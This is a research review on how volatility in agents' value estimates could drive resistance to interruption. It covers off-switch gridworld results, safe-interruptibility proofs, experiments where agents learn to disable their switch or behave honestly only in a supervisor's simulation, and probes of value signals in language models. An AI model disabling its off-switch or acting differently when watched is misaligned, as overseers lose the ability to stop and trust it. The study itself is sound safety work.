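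The coding agent's estimate went 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, and the run then succeeded. Its squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.71, nearly three times the average of 0.25. The estimates could still be right, because the limit applies to the average over runs. The table gives a set of possible runs that includes this one and in which every estimate is exact.

| Path of the estimate | Share of runs | Squared movement |
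|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 44.6% | 0.13 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 11.9% | 0.43 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 1 | 5.4% | 0.71 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0 | 0.6% | 1.51 |

Half of these runs succeed, as the first estimate implies, and their average movement, weighted by frequency, is 0.25. The more volatile paths exceed this average because the common ones are at or below it.

A single run can still be too volatile to have plausibly come from an exact estimate. Movement is never negative, so if it averages 0.25, it can reach 5 in at most 5% of runs. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 and then to 2.065, and their numerical work suggests that the true figure is about 1.31. They find no equivalent test for a single run with too little movement. An exact estimate can rise in tiny steps, and so show very little movement, if a task consists of many small risks and the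 agent happens to survive them all.

An estimate that looks volatile may also be well within the limit. For the web-research agent that Li and colleagues followed, the estimate jumped 30 points. But if the agent's answer was correct, the squared movement for the whole run was 0.105, half of the 0.21 that a first estimate of 70% allows.

Many tasks also give rewards along the way, and in those tasks the TD error measures surprise better than the change in the value estimate does. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent ten steps from the goal expects a return of 40. After one step it expects 41, but it also received a reward of −1 for the step, so the TD error is zero.

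Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived a formula for the variance of an agent's total reward under a fixed policy. The variance at each state is the part that the next step contributes plus a discounted average of the variance after it. Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues, in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods*, express the first part as a squared TD error:

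v(s) = E[ δ² + γ² v(s′) ]

Here v is the variance of the total reward and γ is the discount factor. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the variance equals the expected sum of squared TD errors, with later errors discounted. This equality requires exact value estimates. When the estimates are wrong, Sherstan and colleagues show that the discrepancy is at most three times a quantity that covers both the squared error in the estimate and the errors that accumulate later in the run.

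An experimenter using these limits must know the scale of the rewards. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if the possible rewards have no known bounds, any sequence of estimates could be the normal result of exact forecasting. A success probability avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1.

### Testing for excess volatility

If the average squared movement over many runs is reliably above the limit, the estimates are wrong. Augenblick and Rabin turn this into a test that also works on unfinished runs. They measure uncertainty as V(1 − V) and show that over any stretch of a run, the average squared movement of an exact estimate equals the average fall in uncertainty. An experimenter can subtract one from the other in each run and check whether the average difference is zero. The test suits studies of interruption because when a run ends with a stop request, the experimenter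 can't observe whether it would have succeeded.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" recommends its test only when the movement in all runs adds up to at least 3, which takes about 12 complete runs that start at 0.5. Among more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events, there was 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices in a large sports-betting market showed almost no excess movement once very rapid changes were removed.

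Noise biases the result upwards. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the errors add an average of 2σ² of squared movement per step. A standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.25 over 50 steps, which is the whole allowance for a task that starts at 0.5. If the experimenter estimates success by continuing the run 20 times from each step, a true value that stays at 0.5 will show an average movement of 1.25 over the same 50 steps. The test can't distinguish noise in the agent's estimate from noise in the measurement, so a positive result requires a separate check on the measurement.

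A negative result doesn't prove the estimates are exact. Claude Opus 4.5's stated confidence fell in 97% of the coding runs that Kaddour and colleagues studied, and exact estimates can't fall on average. Yet if an agent's estimates followed Claude's averages at the three checkpoints, their squared movement would be 0.084, less than the 0.10 fall in uncertainty, so the test would find no excess. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) offers a broader test of the martingale property. This test draws an artificial outcome from each forecast and checks whether the previous forecast was calibrated for that outcome.

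Errors in language models' stated beliefs can produce too little movement as well as too much. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' beliefs before and after reasoning on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and reviews of academic papers. Models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, which produces too little movement for the certainty gained. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), by contrast, some of the movement had no basis in events. When the eight models tested kept the same forecast of the final outcome, their confidence rose on average after they reported progress. It rose even when the report was false, though by less.

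An agent acts on the estimate it has, so a mistaken rise can lead to resistance just as a justified one can, but mistaken rises can carry the estimate over the threshold more often. Twenty independent estimates with a standard deviation of 0.2 would produce squared movement of about 1.5, six times the allowance for a task that starts at 0.5. The 64% calculation therefore describes a noisy estimate, such as one from an unreliable critic, better than it describes an exact one.

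If the estimate is exact, the martingale property limits how often the agent can resist. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5 and the agent will disable its switch at 0.8. The estimate can reach 0.8 in at most 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of runs, since otherwise its average across runs would exceed 0.5. The actual share depends on when the agent learns how the task is going. If it learns gradually whether it will succeed, the share can be close to 62.5%. If everything depends on a coin toss at the end, the estimate stays at 0.5 until it is too late to resist, and the share is zero.

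### Would a far-sighted agent ignore the swings?

The main objection to these predictions is that a capable agent would plan ahead. It would expect its estimate to rise and fall, decide whether resisting was worthwhile based on its average prospects, and ignore temporary swings.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. The agent can give up a fixed amount of reward once to remove the threat permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, tolerating the threat is worth about 50, and removing it is worth 99 minus the reward given up. The agent should therefore remove the threat immediately if that amount is below about 49, and never if it is higher. Waiting can't help, because the agent faces the same situation at every step until it is shut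 down.

Most tasks change, and a far-sighted agent can plan for the changes. Suppose the supervisor is certain to stop the coding agent before it finishes unless the agent disables its off-switch. The agent's estimate of the value of finishing is 0.5 now and will soon become 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If disabling the switch carries a penalty of 0.6, doing it now is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and never doing it is worth 0. Waiting, and disabling the switch only if the estimate rises to 0.9, is worth 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15. The agent's best plan is to wait, so it disables the switch in half of all runs, whereas it would never do so if the estimate were fixed at 0.5.

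If the cost is 0.3, disabling the switch immediately is worth 0.2, but waiting is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. The agent therefore waits again, and it disables the switch in half of all runs, whereas with fixed prospects it would do so in every run. Planning gives the same pattern as the convexity result, with swings raising resistance in the first case and lowering it in the second. More uncertainty made the robot in the off-switch game more deferential, but that robot could learn more only by asking the human. Here the agent learns from the task itself.

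The objection holds if the agent has to choose before it learns more, or if it is likely to be stopped while it waits. With a cost of 0.3, the agent does better to act immediately if the chance of an early stop exceeds one third. The objection also holds for noisy estimates, provided the agent knows they are noisy and averages them before acting.

The effect of a swing also depends on how much the agent would lose by being stopped. Suppose it expects 100 further tasks worth 0.5 each. With permanent shutdown, it would lose 50 plus the value of the current task, so a swing in that value from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the loss only from 50.3 to 50.7. The swing then hardly matters unless the agent would lose very close to 50 by resisting. If an interruption ends only the current task, the agent keeps the other 100 either way, and the same swing more than doubles the loss, from 0.3 to 0.7.

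All of this assumes that the agent plans. Thornley's theorem assumes that it plans by backward induction, meaning that it predicts what it would choose at the next step in each possible situation and uses those predictions to choose now. Thorstad notes that some authors reject backward induction as a principle of choice over time. An agent that decides afresh at every step, using only its current estimate, has no plan to stop it from acting on a temporary swing in that estimate, even if the swing is pure noise.

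## Reinforcement learning experiments on value estimates and interruption

An agent with a noisy value estimate can cross its threshold for resisting interruption much more often than one with an exact estimate. Reinforcement learning researchers have measured the errors in learned estimates, mostly in video games, and have separately tested whether agents learn to avoid interruption, mostly in small grid worlds. Most of this work predates 2025 and uses agents far simpler than today's, but it shows the mechanisms clearly.

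### Why learned estimates err

Many agents estimate a value for each action. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then keeps choosing its best actions. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target after each step:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the agent learns one estimate from another. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn before an episode ends, but an error in the estimate for a later situation spreads to the estimates for earlier ones.

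Taking the maximum biases these errors upwards. Suppose the coding agent can choose between two repairs, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate is 0.7, and in the fourth both are 0.3. The higher estimate therefore averages 0.6, so the target is 0.1 too high on average even though neither estimate is biased. The overestimate can grow with the number of options. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that if all actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average overestimate is (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m actions, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

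In *Double Q-learning*, Hasselt (2010) proposed keeping two separate sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value. In the example, the second set's errors are independent of the choice, so its estimate of the chosen repair averages 0.5, the correct value. Hasselt also showed that the method can underestimate. If one repair has a true success rate of 0.6 and the other 0.5, the first set picks the worse repair a quarter of the time. The second set's estimate then averages 0.575, slightly below the better repair's 0.6, whereas taking the maximum of a single set would average 0.675.

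Van Hasselt and colleagues note that if all action values were too high by the same amount, the agent would still rank its actions correctly. This does not carry over to a stop request when the algorithm treats interruption as the end of the episode, because it then sets the value of being stopped to 0 and takes no maximum there. Overestimation therefore raises the estimated value of continuing but not of being stopped, so the value gap widens. In the graded formula with τ at 0.1, an overestimate of 0.1 would raise an agent's chance of resisting from 4.7% to 12% if its net gap was −0.3.

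Bootstrapping can also make an estimate drift during an episode. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally good actions at each of 20 steps, with errors of ±0.02 in their estimated values. Each step back from the end then adds 0.01 to the average overestimate. An agent with a true success rate of 0.5 would start with an average estimate of 0.7, which would sink towards 0.5 even if nothing went wrong. An exact estimate can't drift on average, so the excess-volatility test could in principle detect this. If real agents showed this pattern, their reasons to resist interruption would be most exaggerated early in a task.

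### How large the errors are

The best measurements of overestimation come from agents that play Atari 2600 games. In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues studied the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate action values, and found that it overestimated them in all 49 games they tested. In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew enormously while the agent's scores fell. Their alternative, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second set of estimates. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

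Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN only partly corrected the problem. It still overestimated in 56 of 57 games, because the older copy makes much the same errors as the current network. Their algorithm trains two value functions, each of which learns from the other. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and outscored Double DQN in 47, with an overall score 31% higher. When they gave the two functions entirely separate networks, the estimates often became too low and the improvement in score shrank to 23%, so lower estimates did not always accompany better play.

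Nagarajan and colleagues compared each prediction with the reward the agent later collected and averaged the differences over all steps in their test episodes. An estimate that is always 10 points too high gets the same average as one that alternates between 30 too high and 10 too low. Their figures therefore measure the estimates' average error, but not their volatility.

Another kind of instability comes from learning itself. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single network update changed the agent's top-rated action. It changed in about 9% of situations for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a quite different agent. They had also asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of situations. The median guess was 1,000, but the actual number was about one. Late in training, when performance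 had stopped improving, each update still changed the top action in around 5% of situations, so many of the changes served no purpose.

Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of the changes one at a time. The changes persisted when the training data stayed fixed and when the agent learned from actual outcomes instead of its own later estimates. The changes dropped sharply when a linear function replaced the deep network. They also became rarer under an algorithm that widens the difference in estimated value between the best action and the second best, which suggests that many changes involve near-ties.

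Near-ties matter for preventive resistance because an agent may need only one action to disable its off-switch. The Double DQN agent received an update every 16 frames, or about 1,100 in a five-minute game. If the agent rated disabling a switch almost as highly as leaving it alone, one of those updates might briefly make disabling it the higher-rated action. This is an extrapolation, because the Atari games had no off-switch, and it applies only to agents that learn while acting. If a language model's weights stay fixed during a task, its estimates can change only because of what it reads and writes or because of randomness in how it generates text.

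### Critics in language model training

Long tasks create an extra difficulty for a language model's critic. Each token (a word or part of a word) usually counts as a step, so a long piece of reasoning can have thousands of steps and a single reward at the end. The critic can learn from that final reward, from its own later estimates, or from a mixture. Proximal policy optimization normally uses a mixture, set by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. The weight on the final reward is multiplied by λ for each step back from the end.

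With λ at 0.95, the final reward makes up only 0.6% of the critic's training target for a token 100 steps earlier. The rest comes from the critic's own later estimates, so the critic inherits their bias. With λ at 1, the critic learns only from outcomes, which avoids this bias but makes the signal much noisier. For example, if the true chance of success is 0.5, every outcome is 0 or 1 and so differs from the correct value by 0.5. Longer reasoning makes λ harder to choose, because a value that carries the reward back over 100 tokens may not carry it back over 10,000.

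Besides this difficulty, critics are inaccurate and computationally demanding, which has led many developers to replace them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, so it makes no step-by-step value estimates.

### What an interruption teaches

An on-policy agent learns the value of what it actually does, including anything an interruption makes it do. If an interruption ends the episode with a reward of 0, no further reward follows, so the TD error is 0 − V, where V is the agent's current value estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 0.9 falls by 0.09, and an estimate of 0.2 falls by 0.02.

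A lower estimate teaches the agent to avoid interruption only if another action leads to a situation with a higher estimate, such as one in which the off-switch no longer works. Actor-critic agents, which train a policy alongside a critic, also use the TD error to adjust the policy directly, so an error of −0.9 reduces the probability of the latest action more than an error of −0.2 does. Both kinds of agent at first learn avoidance fastest where their estimates are high.

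As the agent experiences interruptions, its value estimates come to include them. If half of all runs are interrupted at a point where continuing is worth 0.9, the estimate settles at 0.45. Each interruption then produces an error of −0.45 and each uninterrupted run an error of +0.45, so the errors average to zero. The agent still has an incentive to disable the switch, because doing so would raise the value from 0.45 to 0.9. Where continuing is worth 0.2, disabling the switch would gain 0.1. If disabling it reduces reward by 0.3, the agent should learn to do so in the first case but not in the second.

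Swings in the estimate do not change the average size of these corrections. An estimate that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 falls by 0.09 or 0.01 when an interruption comes. The average fall is 0.05, the same as for a steady estimate of 0.5. But the swings can change the agent's behavior. If the chance of interruption is 50%, disabling the switch gains 0.25 with the steady estimate, which is less than the 0.3 penalty for disabling it. With the swinging estimate, disabling the switch gains 0.45 at the high points, so the agent should learn to disable it there.

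GRPO trains a model without a critic, which changes what the model learns from an interruption. If an interrupted attempt counts as a failure, its penalty depends on how often the model succeeds at the task, and is the same whether the attempt was going well or badly. Suppose a supervisor interrupts one attempt in a group of eight. If the other seven succeed, the group average is 0.875 and the interrupted attempt scores −0.875 in the simplest version of the method. If only one of the others succeeds, the interrupted attempt scores −0.125. Every token in that attempt receives the same penalty, including tokens that had nothing to do with the interruption.

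### Interruption as a forced action

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so going out yields an average reward of 0.5. Because the robot treats the operator's interventions as part of the task, it learns to stay indoors, even though the operator wants it to fetch boxes.

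Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. When the operator presses the button, a fixed policy such as "step back from the edge" chooses the robot's actions. The robot records these actions as its own. Whether it then learns to avoid the button depends on its learning rule.

One of their examples compares Q-learning with Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm. An agent can stay in a safe place and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a better place and earn 1 per step. In the better place, an interruption may force it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the safe place is worth 1.8 and the better place is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions come at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa's target uses the action that the agent takes next, including a forced one, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay in the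 safe place. Q-learning's target uses the best available action even when the agent is forced to take another, so a Q-learning agent still values the better place at 2 and moves there.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it learns to act as though no further interruption will come. Sarsa is not, but a slightly modified version, Safe Sarsa, is. Its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment.

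The result shows that an agent can have a high value estimate and still have no reason to avoid interruption. The Q-learning agent wrongly expects as much reward after an interruption as without one, so its value gap is close to zero whatever its estimate, and it is indifferent to being interrupted.

The guarantee covers only what the agent learns in the limit, after trying every action in every situation infinitely often. To leave room for that exploration, the agent must ignore some presses of the button, though a shrinking share over time. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, it ignores 14% of presses after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all policy-search methods can be made safe in this way. These methods include the main ones for training language models by reinforcement learning. Scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown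 at 2 a.m., raise a further problem, because the agent should prepare for them without resisting them.

### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues tested these predictions in their off-switch gridworld. One square on the direct route to the goal has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by first taking a longer route and pressing a button. The grid represents a warehouse with a narrow corridor, where interruptions keep the agent from colliding with workers. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

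The reward strongly favours pressing the button. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button takes 14. On the direct route, half the episodes return 40 and half return −100, for an average of −30. The detour always returns 36. Leike and colleagues therefore also score each agent on a safety measure, hidden from the agent, that counts reward only in uninterrupted episodes. The direct route scores 40 on this measure and the detour scores 36.

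Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each, with 20 runs per agent, and removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic, learned to press the button that disables the switch. Rainbow, an off-policy agent based on DQN, ignored the button. They report the scores as averaged curves, in which disabling the switch makes a difference of only 4 points. The curves don't show in how many runs the agent pressed the button.

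Rainbow's good behaviour depended on learning from the move it actually made, and Leike and colleagues had to change their code to ensure this. An interruption held the agent in place by replacing its chosen move left with a move up. Had Rainbow learned from the move it chose, it would have found that moving left often failed on that square, and it would have treated the interruption as part of the task.

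An agent's behaviour towards the switch depends on whether the quantity its algorithm optimises includes the effects of forced actions. Leike and colleagues had linked the difference between the agents to on-policy and off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this was not the deciding factor. They trained four algorithms on a smaller version of the gridworld for 100 million steps. Q-learning left the switch alone and ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as expected. But Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm that works like Safe Sarsa, also left it alone. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and favour those that collect more reward, disabled it.

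Their proofs also distinguish two ways of adapting to interruption. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for interruptions at later steps but not at the current one, so it has an incentive to steer towards places with fewer interruptions, which is preventive resistance. Evolution strategies can also learn to influence the supervisor's decision at the current step. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor simulates the agent and aborts the real task if the simulated agent cheats. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task.

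Ignoring interruptions has a drawback, because an algorithm that learns as if nobody will override its actions also learns as if it can't lose control of them in other ways. In a companion gridworld, the agent can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its actions become random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

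### When interruption is part of the world

The protection disappears if an interruption reaches the learning algorithm as an ordinary event in the environment. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learning agent that earned 10 points per step in a target square and lost 1 per step elsewhere. A simulated human sometimes pressed a button and moved the agent away from the target. The agent could go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

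With no interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 points per trial. When interruptions began only after training, it earned 5,655 and never disabled the button. When interruptions happened during training, it learned to disable the button and earned 9,945. Disabling the button lowered its score by 22 points but avoided a loss of about 4,300.

This is consistent with Orseau and Armstrong's proof. In their framework, the algorithm treats an interruption as one of its own actions, and its update target uses a better action instead. In Riedl and Harrison's grid, an interruption leaves the agent in a worse square, where even the best action is worth less than staying on the target square would have been, so the agent's estimates include the loss.

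The agent that was interrupted only after training had learned that the target square was very valuable, and its position there was secure until the human pressed the button. Despite this high estimate, it did not resist, because it had never learned that the button would reduce its reward or that disabling the button would help. A more capable agent might work this out without having experienced an interruption.

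| Agent | How interruption enters learning | Disables the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| A2C (Leike and colleagues) | Forced actions affect the value estimates | Yes |
| Rainbow (Leike and colleagues) | Recorded as the agent's own action | No |
| Q-learning (Langlois and Everitt) | Recorded as the agent's own action | No |
| Virtual Sarsa (Langlois and Everitt) | Target uses the agent's own policy | No |
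| Ordinary Sarsa (Langlois and Everitt) | Target uses the forced action | Yes |
| Evolution strategies (Langlois and Everitt) | Reduces total reward | Yes |
| Q-learning (Riedl and Harrison) | Moves the agent to a worse square | Yes |
| Q-learning (Riedl and Harrison) | Absent during training | No |

Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the lost reward from the agent. When the human presses the button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulation in which it keeps earning reward. Afterwards, a copy of the agent that does not learn brings the real machine back to the target before the agent returns to the real world. The agent recorded the full 9,967 points and did not disable the button, even though the real machine spent 263 steps away from its task or on the way back. Without this return step, the agent recorded 9,758 points, and in one altered layout it learned to disable the button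 every time.

The method depends on a convincing simulation. If the simulated task were easier than the real one, the agent might learn to seek interruption. Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to work on an agent that can inspect or change its own code. Many coding agents today can at least edit the software around them.

Agents that learn together can undo the protection in another way. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The driver of the front car sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when the second car is too close. The second car learns to prevent these interruptions by following closely.

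El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learning agents keep a form of safe interruptibility if each agent can see what all the others did. Agents that see only their own actions lose it, because they can't tell a forced action by another agent from a change in the environment. The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to leave those steps out of learning. This works only if the interruption does not depend on where the step leads. If a supervisor always interrupted agents on their way into one room, agents that left out those steps would learn that the room was unreachable.

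### Whether anyone varied volatility

These interruption experiments varied the learning algorithm, the timing of interruptions, the layout of the grid or the information that agents received, but none varied the volatility of the agent's value estimate. The off-switch gridworld does contain a large swing in that estimate. If the interrupting square came halfway along the ten-step direct route, an exact on-policy estimate would be −25 just before the square, then jump to 45 if the agent got through or drop to −95 if it did not. But the interruption itself causes this swing, and its size is the same in every episode, so there are no calm runs to compare with volatile ones.

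The closest evidence is a side effect of training in Langlois and Everitt's experiment. Late in the experiment, Virtual Sarsa's average probability of disabling the switch rose, although theory predicts that it will leave the switch alone. Individual runs were moving back and forth between the two behaviors. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate, which lets each new experience keep changing the value estimates. If they are right, unstable estimates led an agent to resist interruption preventively when it otherwise had no incentive to. But the instability arose between episodes, as the agent learned, and they did not test whether swings during a single episode have the same effect.

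## Signs of value estimates inside language models

A language model agent usually runs without a critic, so any value estimate it has must be in its activations, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. If nothing in the activations tracks expected success, the agent might still resist interruption, but not because of volatile value estimates.

### Prediction errors in simple games

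Some of the first evidence came from games much simpler than the tasks agents do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, play a small game described in text. In each round, the model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose again to collect a reward. It played 100 runs of 30 rounds each, with random moves in the first seven rounds. The model often found the best route, and a Q-learning algorithm explained its choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards.

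Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features at a time. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning algorithm's TD errors. When they set this feature to zero, Llama scored significantly worse and played less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature least related to the TD error did not make Llama play less like a Q-learner.

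In this game, signals inside the model tracked changes in its expected reward and affected its choices. But the prompt stated the rewards, and the model had many rounds to learn from them, whereas a coding agent typically makes one attempt and learns the result at the end. Demircan and colleagues also found similar signals when Llama predicted the next stop on a random walk that had no rewards. A signal that resembles a TD error may therefore reflect surprise about what comes next, regardless of whether it is better than expected.

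### A sparse set of value coordinates

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a model's estimate of its own success. They recorded the activations at one layer while a model answered questions, mostly in mathematics. They then trained a value probe, a small two-layer network, to turn the activations at each token into a single number. At the end of an answer, the probe's target is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At earlier tokens, the target is the probe's own next estimate. Training minimises the sum of the squared TD errors:

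loss = E[ δ₁² + δ₂² + … ]

This choice affects measurements of volatility. If training adjusts both estimates in each pair, the probe can reduce the loss by smoothing its estimates, so it would understate sudden swings. For example, if the true chance of success jumps from 0.5 to 1 one step before the end, reporting 0.5, 1, 1 gives a loss of 0.25, while reporting 0.5, 0.75, 1 gives 0.125.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the layer's coordinates, the individual numbers that make up its activations, by the total weight the probe gave them. After they removed all but the top-ranked coordinates, less than 1% of the total, the probe predicted about as well. Before the model started its answer, this reduced probe scored 0.67 on average across four models and two benchmarks, where guessing scores 0.5. Predicting from the question's length alone scored 0.62. At the end of the answer, the probe mostly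 scored above 0.8.

To test whether the model needs these coordinates, they set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and gave the model MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, normally solved 75.2%. Its accuracy fell to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of random coordinates. Accuracy varied widely by layer, with 37.0% for layer 2 and 1.2% for layer 5. When they instead removed coordinates chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding important ones, average accuracy was 65.8%.

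They also checked whether the damage extended to tasks that need little reasoning, using layer 2:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Normal accuracy | After zeroing value coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematical reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

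Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, not conclusive evidence of causation. They name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might pick out different coordinates, and the chosen coordinates might overlap with ones that simply have large activations.

A model that lost track of its chance of success might give up too early or persist too long, but that alone wouldn't obviously stop it from solving most of the problems it could solve before. These coordinates may instead carry information the model needs for reasoning, which would also make them good predictors of whether it will succeed. To show that they work as a value estimate, an experimenter would have to raise or lower them slightly and find that the model behaves as if its chance of success had changed.

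The same paper reports coordinates that track changes in value. Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs, had the model finish it several times from the end of each paragraph, and took the change in its success rate from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors, again from a small share of the coordinates. They call these coordinates "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. In the examples shown, one coordinate in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

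These are changes within a single answer, so they bear more directly on volatility than the value coordinates do. However, Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3, so the result mainly shows that it can tell large gains from large losses. They also used the probe to choose among four candidate next steps, which raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. This shows that an outside program can use the information, but not that the model itself does.

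### Is the probe reading the task or the attempt?

Like the stated confidence that Hathidara studied, a probe may predict success just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent solves one repair task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success, and every attempt at the second a 10% chance, scores 0.90 over the 20 runs but only 0.5 at telling successes from failures on the same task. Its estimate also stays the same throughout an attempt, so it has no volatility.

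This problem affects the value coordinates directly. Xu and colleagues identified them by their predictions before the answer began. At that point the model has the same input for every attempt at a question, so those predictions can reflect only the question and how well the model handles questions like it.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested how much of a typical probe's success comes from the difficulty of the problem. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether its final answer will be correct. At the fourth token, the probe scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. A measure of difficulty that ignored the attempt scored 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

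Bulut separately tested, on two small models and with the analysis fixed in advance, whether signals from the first 512 tokens improved on a prediction from the question alone. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the uncertainty range for the change was −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate effect is still possible. Bulut does not claim that internal states never carry information about the attempt.

A model that has a value estimate can still score near 0.5 within a task if the attempts' chances of success haven't diverged much yet. At the start of a task, even an exact estimate is the same for every attempt, so it can't separate the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Suppose half the attempts now have a 60% chance of success and the other half have 40%. An exact estimate would score 0.60. With chances of 55% and 45%, it would score 0.55.

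### Tracking success over long agent tasks

Coding agents provide a better test, because their runs last long enough for their chances of success to change. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs by two open-weight models, with a median length of 52 steps. They recorded the models' activations and ran the project's tests after every edit. Probes on these activations detected whether the current code passed all its tests, scoring up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2.

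The probes could also predict the state of the code after edits the agent had not yet made. On one benchmark, the score for Laguna-XS.2 fell from about 0.82 for the current code to 0.65 for the code 25 steps later. On the other, it fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Some of this accuracy comes from detecting the state of the current code rather than predicting edits, because the median run contains only two edits and the code often stays the same for many steps. The scores also combine runs on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may raise them.

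Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used some of the same runs to compare attempts within tasks. Each model had attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. They trained probes on the activations after one, three, five and ten turns and tested whether the probes could tell which attempts at the same task would succeed. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the probes ranked them correctly an average of 50.9% of the time for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 51.3% for Laguna-XS.2. The same activations almost perfectly predicted which software project the agent was working on.

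For Laguna-XS.2, the sample was large enough to rule out a true score of about 0.554 or more. In the simple two-group example, that would mean the readable part of the estimate moved by at most about 0.05 in either direction. Swings of 0.05 raised resistance only from 4.7% to 5.3% in the graded formula, so if the estimate's early movements are this small, they would do little to make an agent resist.

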